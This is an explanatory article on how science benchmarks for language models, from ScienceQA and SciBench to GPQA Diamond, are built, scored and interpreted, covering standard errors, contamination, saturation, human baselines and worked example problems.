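# Science benchmarks for language models, from ScienceQA to GPQA and after: how they are built, scored and read

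## What a science benchmark consists of

A science benchmark is a fixed set of questions in physics, chemistry, biology and related subjects, with reference answers and a grading rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A question and its reference answer together are called an item. An evaluator gives the model every question, and a script marks each answer right or wrong. The model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right, so 180 right answers out of 200 is an accuracy of 90%.

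The questions have become much harder since 2022. ScienceQA uses questions from school curricula, SciBench uses college textbook problems with numerical answers, and GPQA uses questions that specialists wrote and checked. Evaluators mostly run GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions.

Builders of science benchmarks at every level do the same jobs, in roughly this order. They find questions, choose the answer format, check the questions for mistakes, decide how to present them to a model, write the grading rule and, if they have the money and time, measure how well people do on the same questions.

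### From question to score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. In 43.3% of them the authors wrote new items by hand, 42.6% reused items from older benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing material, and 31.2% had a language model generate items. The shares overlap because only a third of the benchmarks used a single source. Where the questions come from limits what a score can show. The review gives the example of an exam that bans calculators. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score is no evidence that a model can handle awkward ones.

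A multiple-choice item lists the possible answers, one of which is correct. *Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced ScienceQA, gives the example of deciding whether a baby's hand opening a cabinet door exerts a push or a pull. A free-response item lists no options, so the model has to produce the answer itself. *SCIBENCH* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem on the ratio of the energy a black body emits at 450 nanometres to the energy it emits at 700 nanometres, at 298 kelvin (about room temperature). The reference answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

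Chance level is the score that random guessing would earn, which is 50% on questions with two options, such as "push" or "pull", and 25% on questions with four. The number of options in ScienceQA varies from item to item, and random guessing scores 39.83%. A model that scores 60% on ScienceQA is therefore about 20 points above chance, while a model that scores 60% on GPQA Diamond, where every item has four options, is 35 points above it.

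A second person who knows the subject usually then checks the questions, but this check can miss many errors. For example, expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the very hard problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. But in June 2026, an update described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem loses the point, so these errors limit the score that even a perfect model can reach.

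To run the model, the evaluator writes a prompt, decides whether to include a few solved examples, and may ask the model to reason before it answers. The reasoning it writes out is called its chain of thought. For the cabinet door question, this might be "The hand applies a force to the door, and the door moves towards the hand, so the force is a pull." Answers vary from run to run because a model normally picks each next word partly at random, so careful evaluators repeat the whole test and average the scores.

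Inspect, evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides an evaluation into a dataset of samples, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. Two laboratories can use the same dataset with different solvers or scorers. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and the degree of randomness.

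The grading rule determines whether a response earns a point. Exact matching is the most common method, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used it for at least part of their scoring. For GPQA Diamond, Vals AI uses a script that searches the model's output for a phrase such as "answer is (C)" (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). Wang and colleagues accept any number within 5% of the reference. Strict rules can push scores below chance. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and three weak models scored 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get about 25%. All of these methods are answer-only scoring, which ignores how the model reached its result. Step-level scoring also judges the intermediate steps, which takes far more work because a person or a machine has to read them.

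A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the 445-paper review compared their results with one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the test conditions and any important differences between the human and model tests. The meaning of "human level" depends on these details. The ScienceQA baseline comes from paid online workers with at least a high-school education, while the baseline for a small set of SciBench exam questions comes from students who took the course.

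### How precise a score is

A benchmark is a sample. Its builders could have written other questions of the same kind, and the model would have done a little better or worse on those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from an imaginary, endless supply of similar questions. For items marked right or wrong, the uncertainty in the score is then the standard error

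SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. About 95% of the time the score on the whole supply lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one.

A model with 90% accuracy on the 4,241 test items of ScienceQA has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 4,241) = 0.0046, about 0.5 percentage points. At the same accuracy on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) = 0.0213, about 2.1 points.

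A comparison of two models includes the noise in both scores. If each model answers a separate sample of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which for two models near 90% is 1.4 times the standard error of one score.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard error at 90% | 95% interval | Gap between two models needed to rule out noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
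| ScienceQA test set | 4,241 | 0.5 points | 89.1% to 90.9% | about 1.3 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.1 points | 85.8% to 94.2% | about 5.9 points |

The standard error grows as accuracy falls towards 50%, where it reaches 0.8 points on ScienceQA and 3.6 on GPQA Diamond. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for these calculations, therefore warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

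When two models answer the same items, a better way to compare them is to take the difference in their scores item by item. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If the two models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap on GPQA Diamond falls from 3.0 points to 2.1. This method requires item-level results, which leaderboards that print only totals omit.

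Asking each question several times also helps, though it cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having a small number of questions. For a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller computes the smallest gap between two models that a paired comparison would detect four times out of five. It is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. These figures are larger than those in the table partly because he assumes models that average 50%, and partly because a gap must be larger to be detected reliably than to be found significant once.

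Whether that last uncertainty counts depends on which kind of accuracy the reader wants to know. The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), separates benchmark accuracy, the score on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, the score on the wider set of similar questions. The formula above suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, where the items are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistent answers. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. Someone asking which model is better at graduate-level science wants the generalized figure, with its wider margin of error.

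Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Noise in the scores also limits how well outsiders can audit developers' claims. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight models and found that none of its scores differed significantly from the reported ones, most of which came from the models' developers. This is reassuring about large exaggerations, but Epoch AI's standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the comparison would not have detected a score inflated by 3 points.

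### Contamination and saturation

The standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from which questions were drawn. A score can also be wrong because of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the model's training data. For example, a student might post the worked solution to a textbook problem on a web forum, where a developer's crawler collects it. If the problem later appears in a benchmark, the model may produce the right answer without solving it.

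Deleting exact copies of test items from the training data does not fully prevent contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that also counts reworded and translated test items as contamination. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes experiments in which training on masked or otherwise distorted copies of test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same domain. Benchmark builders try to prevent contamination by choosing material that is hard to scrape or by keeping the questions private. The SciBench team extracted its problems from PDF files by hand. This makes it less likely that a model has trained on the benchmark's own text, but the same textbook problems may still be on the web in another form.

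A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is now saturated. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and in its final table, from September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%. One item is worth half a point, so fewer than two items separate first place from third. Using total scores alone, the formula for two models cannot distinguish the leader from any of the 23 models below it, the last of which has 90.91%. An item-by-item comparison might separate a few of them from the leader.

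*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top scores cluster well below that, say around 40%, the benchmark is stagnant, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models pass the human baseline, because those models can still differ from each other.

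By Akhtar and colleagues' index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show high or very high saturation. The index counts large tests as saturated too readily because, to stop very big benchmarks from dominating, it estimates noise using the square root of the number of items. This treats a 4,241-item test as if it had about 65 items. With scores around 90%, such a test would be rated highly saturated once the top five models were within about 3 points of one another, although the ordinary standard error formula can separate models 1.3 points apart. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot by itself distinguish a saturated benchmark from one on which progress has stalled. Still, their finding that larger tests take longer to saturate is consistent with the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

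### What a correct answer can come from

Even on a clean, unsaturated benchmark, a model can answer correctly by recalling a fact, reasoning or guessing, and most items involve a mix of these. One of the solved examples in Vals AI's GPQA prompts asks for the energy of the third excited state of a particle in a three-dimensional spring-like potential, and for the number of independent states with that energy. A physicist would start from the energies, (n + 3/2)ħω, and set n = 3 for the third excited state, which gives (9/2)ħω. The number of states is (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which gives 10.

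The four options pair one of two energies with either 3 or 10 states. A model that has learned only that the energies of such a system are multiples of ħω can rule out the two options whose energies have a different form, then guess between the other two with a 50% chance of being right. A model trained on a textbook containing this standard exercise may simply recall "10". If the first model guesses correctly, both get the same point as a model that did the derivation.

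Blind guessing is easy to correct for. If a model solves a share k of four-option items and guesses the rest at random, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so a model that solves 60% of the items scores about 70%. By the same formula, a score of 90% implies that the model solved about 87%. If the model can eliminate some wrong options before guessing, it guesses right more often, and the formula overestimates the share it solved.

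Recall is much harder to subtract from a score, because science questions need it. In an exam, for example, people remember the form of the oscillator's energy levels rather than derive it from nothing. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required knowledge directly before the main test and adjusting the scores so that a missing fact is not counted as a failure of reasoning. For a physics item, that would mean first asking for the energy formula on its own. A model that gives the correct formula but then picks the wrong option has failed at the reasoning. When a model picks the right option, however, answer-only scoring can't show whether it reasoned or recalled the whole exercise.

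## School-level questions: ScienceQA and the sets before it

Before ScienceQA, researchers tested question-answering programs on school science using only text. The Allen Institute for AI released two of the best-known sets, ARC and OpenBookQA, in 2018. Peter Clark, who worked on both, later helped build ScienceQA.

### ARC and OpenBookQA

In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of 7,787 exam questions written for pupils in grades 3 to 9. Most of the questions have four options, and none has a diagram. Simple programs could already answer many exam questions, and the team worried that gains on the easy ones would be mistaken for general progress. So they ran two simple programs over the whole set and sorted the questions by the results.

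One program searched about 50 billion words of web text for a sentence that stated the question together with one of the options. The other looked at which words tend to appear near each other. For two words x and y it computed

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

where p(x, y) is the probability of finding both within ten words of each other, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if the words had nothing to do with each other. The program picked the option whose words had the highest average PMI with the words of the question. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

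The Easy Set includes a question asking which property of air a barometer measures, because "barometer" and "pressure" often appear together on the web. The Challenge Set includes one asking which property of a mineral can be identified just by looking. The answer is lustre, but no web sentence states it in those terms, and "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

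None of the systems that Clark and colleagues tried did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. The best scored 27.11%, against 25.02% for guessing, while most scored between 55% and 65% on the Easy Set. The low Challenge Set scores are partly a product of the filter, and not just evidence of weak reasoning. Nearly all of these systems began by fetching sentences with the same kind of search, and the filter had removed the questions on which that search works. The Challenge Set isn't obviously harder for children, since about 41% of the questions in each set come from grade 8.

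Clark and colleagues released 14 million science sentences with the questions and estimated that these sentences mention relevant knowledge for about 95% of the Challenge Set. For *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) had ten annotators go through Challenge questions. They also found that sufficient supporting text was often available, although a naive search returned irrelevant sentences. The systems of 2018 lacked a way to find the right two or three facts and put them together.

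OpenBookQA tests that step more directly. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, started from 1,326 elementary science facts, such as "metal is a thermal conductor". They showed a paid online worker one fact, asked for a second, everyday fact that combines with it, and then asked for a four-option question that needs both. One question asks which of four things would let the most heat through: new jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. To answer it, the solver has to combine the fact about metal with the fact that steel is a metal.

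The worker then had to check that a search program and a word-association program both failed on the question, and rewrite it if either succeeded. Five other workers answered it, and it stayed in the set only if at least four were right. Of 8,140 questions, 5,957 remained. The team analysed 100 of these and found that 21 could still be answered without the science fact, including one that asks whether clouds on a rainy day are low, white, small or gray.

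Mihaylov and colleagues estimated human accuracy at close to 92% by averaging the same five answers per question that they had used to decide which questions to keep, then subtracting 3 points for sampling error. The subtraction does not correct for the selection, so true human accuracy may well be lower. For example, a question that 80% of people would get right has a 74% chance of being kept, which requires that at least four of the five answers are correct. When it is kept, its five answers are 89% correct on average.

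Existing science question-answering systems scored close to chance on OpenBookQA. Simple neural models trained on the set, including one that saw only the answer options, scored up to 48%, so the workers' wrong options must often have looked wrong even without the question. A model given both the science fact and the question writer's second fact reached 76%.

### What ScienceQA contains

ScienceQA added pictures and written solutions. Lu and colleagues took the questions from IXL Learning, an online practice platform for schools, whose problems follow California's curriculum standards. They extracted the parts of each problem with a script, removed duplicates and faulty items by hand, and shuffled the answer options. Unlike ARC and OpenBookQA, ScienceQA was not filtered to remove questions that simple programs can answer.

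ScienceQA has 21,208 multiple-choice items covering 379 skills, such as reading a food web or identifying the countries of Africa. About half of the items (48.7%) come with an image, usually a diagram, and about a third have neither an image nor a passage of text. Most items also include a lecture on the general background (83.9%) and an explanation of why the answer is correct (90.5%).

ScienceQA has 21,208 items but only 9,122 distinct questions. The other items repeat a question with a different picture, passage or list of options. In the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, a grade 3 item and a grade 5 item both ask which statement is true about the magnetic force in two pairs of magnets, with different pictures. Other items differ only in a detail. For example, "Is the following trait inherited or acquired?" appears in one item about a girl who plays soccer and in another about a boy who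 has a scar on his leg.

Lu and colleagues split ScienceQA's items at random into 12,726 for training, 4,241 for validation and 4,241 for testing. There are only 261 lectures, so on average 68 items share each one, and about 41 of those items are in the training set. The training set therefore covers nearly every kind of question in the test, often in the same words, so the test score of a model trained on it mostly measures how well the model answers familiar kinds of question.

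Natural science is only one of ScienceQA's three subjects, beside social science and what Lu and colleagues call language science. It makes up about 53% of the test items, language about 26% and social science about 21%, calculated from the accuracies they report by subject and overall. A model can therefore gain several points on ScienceQA without getting better at science. The social science items include state capitals and simple economics, and the language items include rhymes, verb tenses and whether a word would appear on a given page of a dictionary.

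The items run from grade 1 to grade 12, but 82% come from grades 3 to 8 and just under 10% from high school. Lu and colleagues describe the high-school items as close to the level of US college admission tests. Some are easier than that suggests, and some have nothing to do with science. One grade 12 item, for example, asks whether a sentence is a run-on.

### One item worked through

Lu and colleagues use as their main example a question about whether a baby's hand pushes or pulls a cabinet door. It comes with a short passage in which the baby wants to know what is inside, her hand applies a force to the door, and the door opens.

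The solver has to know that a push acts away from whoever is pushing and a pull acts towards whoever is pulling. The passage doesn't say which way the cabinet door moves, so the solver has to get that from the picture or from knowing that such doors usually swing outwards. The door moves towards the hand, so the force is a pull.

The options make this question much easier. They show that it is about direction, while in a free-response version "a contact force" would be a reasonable answer. There are also only two options, as in 52% of ScienceQA's items, which is why the chance level for the whole set is so high. Someone who has never heard of forces could still get it right, because people talk about pulling a cabinet open.

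Lu and colleagues trained a small vision-and-language model called Top-Down on different combinations of an item's parts. It scored 39.85% with the question alone and 39.87% with the image alone, both equal to guessing. This is weak evidence for their claim that the dataset is robust, because a model that isn't given the shuffled options has no way to choose between them. The model scored 54.44% with only the question and the options, and 59.02% when the image and passage were added. So the question and options alone accounted for about three quarters of its gain over guessing.

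### What the explanations did for the models

Lu and colleagues built ScienceQA partly to test whether models do better when they write out their reasoning. They tried this with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, and UnifiedQA, a much smaller question-answering model. Neither could process images, so a separate program captioned them.

GPT-3 got no extra training, only two solved examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). It scored 73.97% when the examples showed only the answers. When they also showed the lecture and the explanation, and GPT-3 wrote its own, it scored 75.17%, a gain of 1.20 points. This gain may be due to chance, because two scores near 75% on 4,241 items have to differ by about 1.8 points before chance can be ruled out from the totals alone.

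The result for UnifiedQA is firmer. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model, or continued its training, on the 12,726 training items. It scored 70.12% when trained to produce only the answer and 74.11% when trained to produce the answer followed by the lecture and explanation. With explanations, it also needed only 40% of the training items to match the answer-only version.

Lu and colleagues then gave GPT-3 the reference lecture and explanation as part of the question, to see how much good explanations could raise its accuracy. It rose to 94.13%, 18.96 points above GPT-3's score with its own explanations. They call this an upper bound and take it as a reason to work on generating better explanations. But the reference explanations usually contain the answer. The one for the cabinet door ends by stating that the force is a pull, and the one for the capital of Colorado is "Denver is the capital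 of Colorado." The experiment therefore mostly shows that GPT-3 could copy an answer out of a paragraph. The result with the lecture alone is more informative, because the lecture gives the general rule without the answer. With it, GPT-3 scored 73.59%, no better than with no help. Either GPT-3 had already learned the school-level rules, or it could not apply them to pictures it had not seen.

The captions were often useless. The captioning program described a map with one ocean highlighted as a painting of a penguin on a blue background, and a chart of monthly rainfall in Christchurch as photographs of colourful objects. GPT-3 got both questions wrong. For the rainfall question, it gave averages to a tenth of a millimetre, and it must have made these up.

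Lu and colleagues also asked paid workers to judge the models' explanations. Three workers rated each one, and the majority decided whether it was relevant, correct and complete. For GPT-3, 65.2% of the explanations met all three standards. That is 10 points below its accuracy, so if the rated explanations are typical of the whole test, at least one in eight of its correct answers came with a faulty explanation. In one case GPT-3 correctly answered that crushing a mineral and mixing sand and gravel are both physical changes, but in its explanation it wrote that mixing sand and gravel makes concrete and is a chemical change.

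UnifiedQA's explanations met the standard less often, at 56.9%, although their wording was much closer to that of the reference explanations. A model can learn to reproduce textbook phrasing without getting the content right, so word overlap is a poor way to grade science explanations.

#### Answer first, explanation second

In these experiments both models gave the answer before the explanation. The solved examples in GPT-3's prompt have the form "The answer is C. BECAUSE:", followed by the lecture and the explanation. Since a language model writes from left to right, GPT-3's explanation could not have helped it reach the answer, and is better understood as a justification after the fact. Any benefit had to come from the explanations in the solved examples for GPT-3, and from training for UnifiedQA. Learning to write explanations may have changed how UnifiedQA handles the questions.

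Lu and colleagues also had GPT-3 write the lecture, the explanation or both before the answer on 1,000 test items. It scored between 51.5% and 60.6%, compared with 73.6% when it answered first. They attributed the drop to the length limit, because GPT-3 often stopped or ran out of tokens before it gave an answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found the same drop in a different model and explained it better. A small text-only model they fine-tuned on ScienceQA scored 81.63% when it gave only the answer and 69.32% when it reasoned first. Its outputs were always well under the length limit, so the limit could not have caused the drop. They read 50 of its wrong answers and found that the model had made up a fact about the picture in 56% of them. In one, it wrote that the south poles of two magnets faced each other and correctly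 inferred from this that the magnets would repel, but the picture showed a north pole facing a south pole.

They fixed this by giving the model the image and splitting the work into two stages, with one model writing the reasoning and another using it to choose the answer. With the same two stages, a text-only version scored 78.57% and the version with images scored 85.31%. Reasoning before answering did help on ScienceQA once the model had the image.

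The model that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 69.68% when it wrote an explanation after the answer, about 12 points less than when it gave the answer alone. Lu and colleagues found that the same change raised UnifiedQA's score by 3.99 points, so that gain may not carry over to other models.

### The human baseline, and when models passed it

The human score on ScienceQA, 88.40%, comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Lu and colleagues divided the 4,241 test questions into sets of ten, added five qualifying questions to each set, and gave each set to three workers with at least a high-school education. They discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than four qualifying questions right. Each set of 15 questions paid 50 cents, and the team expected workers to answer about three questions a minute.

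This human baseline comes from adults working fast. At 20 seconds a question, some of the mistakes must be slips, and workers who earn the same either way have little reason to check a diagram twice. But the qualifying questions screened out the weakest workers. There is no baseline for children, for whom the questions were written. The workers did better on items for grades 1 to 6 (91.59%) than on items for grades 7 to 12 (82.42%).

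Models passed this baseline in 2023. The first was a larger version of the two-stage system, which Zhang and colleagues released in February. It scored 90.45% with about 740 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. *SCITUNE* (July 2023) reported 90.03% for its own model and listed the two-stage system at 91.68%. All three scores are above the human baseline. These models had trained on the 12,726 training items, whereas the workers had no practice. GPT-4, with two solved examples and no training on the set, fell short at 83.99%, and scored only 71.49% on the items with images.

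Broken down by subject, the lead over humans looks different from the total:

| Subject | Approximate share of test items | Paid workers | Two-stage system, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 53% | 90.23% | 91.03% |
| Social science | 21% | 84.97% | 93.70% |
| Language | 26% | 87.48% | 86.64% |
| All items | 100% | 88.40% | 90.45% |

About nine tenths of the lead comes from social science, where memorising capitals and maps helps a lot. The gap in natural science is 0.8 points, within the noise for roughly 2,250 items. It is fair to say that in early 2023 a trained model tied with adult workers who answered quickly on school science, and beat them on geography.

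Scores have risen only slightly since then, to 92.29% for a small trained model in *MIND* (2025). The test set-up can make a larger difference. In *Retrieval Meets Reasoning* (2024), the score of Google's Gemini rose from 58.08% to 91.75% when the evaluators gave it relevant textbook knowledge.

### What a high score shows

After the correction for blind guessing, a score of 90.45% on ScienceQA corresponds to knowing about 84% of the answers.

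Many of those answers require only recall, such as the capital of South Carolina or the organ that controls the others. Other items require the solver to read something off a picture and apply one rule, such as that the magnetic force is stronger between magnets that are closer together. One of the harder items shows an ocean food web and asks whether a black rockfish or a sea otter contains matter that was once part of the phytoplankton. The solver traces the arrows back from the otter to the sea urchin and then to the kelp, where the trail ends. That rules out the otter, so the solver can pick the rockfish, the only other option, without tracing its food.

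Most of the remaining mistakes involve misreading pictures. Zhang and colleagues sorted 50 of their system's wrong answers and classed 80% as commonsense mistakes, which include misreading maps, miscounting objects in an image and getting the alphabet wrong. Only 14% were contradictions in the reasoning.

The questions require little calculation. In the genetics items, the solver counts how many of four boxes in a diagram show a certain trait, and the options run from 0/4 to 4/4. A chemistry item shows two containers of blue balls and asks which solution is more concentrated. The solver counts the balls and divides by the volume, but answers "Solution A", "Solution B" or "the same" rather than giving a number.

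## College textbook problems with numerical answers: SciBench

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020, two years before ScienceQA. It tests models at college level and is much broader than ScienceQA, with almost 16,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including college physics, college chemistry, medicine and law.

Wang and colleagues built SciBench because they thought exams like MMLU made models look better at science than they were. The multiple-choice format lets a model guess, and the questions need only what they call basic computation (addition, subtraction, multiplication and exponentiation). A college physics course also needs calculus, differential equations and statistics.

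### The problems and their stored answers

SciBench has 869 problems from ten widely used textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Of these, 692 are text only and 177 include a figure. A separate closed set has 103 problems from seven midterm and final exams in data mining, machine learning and differential equations, so it tests computer science and mathematics rather than natural science. Some of the exam questions are multiple-choice or true-false.

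A typical physics problem gives the eccentricity (0.967) and period (76 years) of Halley's comet and asks for its smallest distance from the Sun. Kepler's third law gives the average size of the orbit, 76^(2/3) = 17.9 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Multiplying by 1 − 0.967 gives 0.59 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, or about 8.9 × 10¹⁰ metres. The reference answer is 8.8 × 10¹⁰.

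Wang and colleagues tried to limit contamination by avoiding problems that are easy to find online or to extract as text, such as the question banks for standardised tests. That protection has weakened because SciBench itself is now online. On Hugging Face, the file for one physical chemistry textbook (*scibench / matter.json*) has 47 problems in plain text, each next to its answer.

Every answer in the textbook set is a single number. If the textbook's answer is √2/π, it is stored as 0.450, rounded to three decimal places. A separate field holds the unit and any power of ten, so an answer of 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ metres is stored as the number 2.2 and the unit "10⁻³¹ m". Because the prompt includes the unit, it often reveals the answer's order of magnitude.

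The 5% grading tolerance replaced an earlier rule that an answer above 1 had to be within 0.1 of the reference. One problem in the Hugging Face file shows why the old rule was too strict. It asks for the work done when a piston with an area of 50 cm² moves 15 cm against a pressure of 1 atmosphere. The exact result is −76 joules, but the old rule would have marked it wrong because the reference is −75. Someone probably rounded the atmosphere to 100,000 pascals.

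However, the new rule is too loose for problems about small changes. In another problem, mercury normally freezes at 234.3 K, and the task is to find its freezing point at the bottom of a column 10 metres high. The reference answer is 234.4 K, but any answer from about 223 K to 246 K earns the point, so a model can get it by repeating the 234.3 K given in the question.

At least three of the 47 reference answers are also faulty:

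- One problem asks for the final speed of an electron accelerated through 100 kilovolts. The reference is 1.88 × 10⁸ metres per second, which comes from Newton's formula for kinetic energy. At more than half the speed of light the solver needs special relativity, which gives 1.64 × 10⁸. A model that does the physics properly loses the point.
- One states that the acceleration of free fall is 8.91 metres per second squared, a misprint for 9.81, and its reference answer of 48 millijoules fits only the correct value.
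- One refers to a table of heat capacities that the file doesn't include.

If the other textbooks have similar error rates, the highest fair score on SciBench is several points below 100%.

### The Planck problem, worked

Wang and colleagues' main example is the black-body problem from the first section. A black body is an ideal object that absorbs all light falling on it and emits light that depends only on its temperature. The task is to calculate the ratio of its energy output at 450 nanometres (blue) to its output at 700 nanometres (red), at 298 K.

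The solver needs Planck's law, which gives the energy at wavelength λ and temperature T:

ρ(λ, T) = 8πhc / [ λ⁵ (e^(hc/λkT) − 1) ]

Here h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. When one output is divided by the other, the factor 8πhc cancels. With λ₁ = 450 nm and λ₂ = 700 nm,

ρ(λ₁) / ρ(λ₂) = (λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1)

The constant hc/k is 0.01439 metre-kelvins. Dividing it by λT gives an exponent of 107.29 for blue and 68.97 for red. Both exponentials are so large that subtracting 1 has a negligible effect, so their ratio is e^(68.97 − 107.29) = e^(−38.32), or about 2.28 × 10⁻¹⁷. The first factor is (700/450)⁵ = 9.11. The product is about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which matches the reference. An object at room temperature emits almost all its energy as infrared, and nearly all of the little visible light it emits is red.

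GPT-4, writing out its reasoning, chose the right law and put the right numbers into it. But it calculated the two outputs separately, without cancelling first, and got the arithmetic badly wrong. It gave 1.23 × 10⁻¹⁶ for blue, where the correct value is 1.67 × 10⁻³¹. Its ratio was 4.39, which would mean that an object at room temperature glows more strongly in blue than in red.

The paper prints this final answer as 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, presumably because 10⁻¹⁶ was the stored unit. If so, the grader compared 4.39 with 2.10. A solution that gave the ratio as 2.1 would then have been marked correct despite being wrong by a factor of 10¹⁶.

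When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write Python code for the same problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic, GPT-4 got the formula wrong. Its code swaps the two wavelengths in the exponentials, which inverts the ratio of the exponentials. With the constants rounded to four figures, the code gives 3.95 × 10¹⁷. The paper prints 3.95 × 10³³, which is the same number in units of 10⁻¹⁶.

Answer-only scoring gives both solutions zero, though a lecturer would give the first one most of the marks, since only the arithmetic is wrong. A calculator could have fixed that mistake. To catch the error in the Python solution, someone had to notice that its answer makes no physical sense.

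### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested seven models on the text problems. The best score was 43.22%, from GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt and Python for the calculations. GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version, scored 42.37% without Python, a difference easily small enough to be due to chance. Weak models scored close to zero. Without solved examples, the small version of Meta's LLaMA-2 scored 1.03% and the large version 2.41%.

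In its best set-up, GPT-4 solved 68% of the problems from the probability textbook but only 23% of those from the classical dynamics textbook.

On the problems with figures, the best score was 13.8%, again from GPT-4 writing code. GPT-4 received captions written by Google's Bard and text extracted by another program instead of the figures themselves, so its score depends partly on the captions. The best open model that could process the images directly scored 7.4%.

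On the exams, GPT-4 with chain of thought and no tools averaged 51.57%, with scores ranging from 16% on the differential equations final to 71% on the machine learning midterm. These scores aren't comparable with the textbook scores because the graders gave partial credit, following the instructors' marking schemes. The instructor of the data mining course supplied class averages for its exams, on which students averaged 80% and 73% and GPT-4 scored 64% and 43%.

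The final version of the paper also reports that GPT-4's score fell from 33.79% to 28.52% when chain-of-thought prompting asked it to think step by step, but this drop is probably an artefact of comparing a new run with an old one. In an earlier version, chain of thought raised the score from 25.09% to 28.52%. The final version has a new baseline but the same chain-of-thought scores for all ten textbooks. The baseline prompt also asked for "a clear and step-by-step solution", so the two conditions were never very different.

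### Ten skills, and how errors moved between them

To find out why the models failed, Wang and colleagues had two college students go through GPT-3.5's wrong attempts at 112 problems that had worked solutions and mark where each went wrong. With GPT-4's help, they condensed the mistakes into ten missing skills: breaking a problem into parts, identifying assumptions, spatial perception, causal reasoning, problem deduction, abstract reasoning, scientific literacy, logical reasoning, calculation, and converting a solution into code. GPT-3.5 then assigned each wrong answer to one missing skill.

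Chain of thought cut calculation mistakes from 29.0% of GPT-3.5's errors to 13.6%. Causal reasoning rose from 18.3% to 32.2%, and breaking a problem into parts from 18.3% to 25.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that chain of thought helps with calculation but less with other skills. However, these are shares of the errors, so when one falls the others have to rise. Multiplying them by GPT-3.5's error rate gives the share of all problems lost to each cause, provided the labels are typical of all its wrong answers:

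| Why GPT-3.5 failed | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 26% of problems | 12% |
| Causal reasoning | 17% | 28% |
| Breaking the problem into parts | 17% | 22% |
| The other seven skills | 31% | 25% |
| All failures | 90% | 88% |

GPT-3.5 lost about 14 fewer points to calculation errors, but its overall score rose by only 2 or 3 points. It still failed most of the problems on which it no longer made calculation errors, for other reasons.

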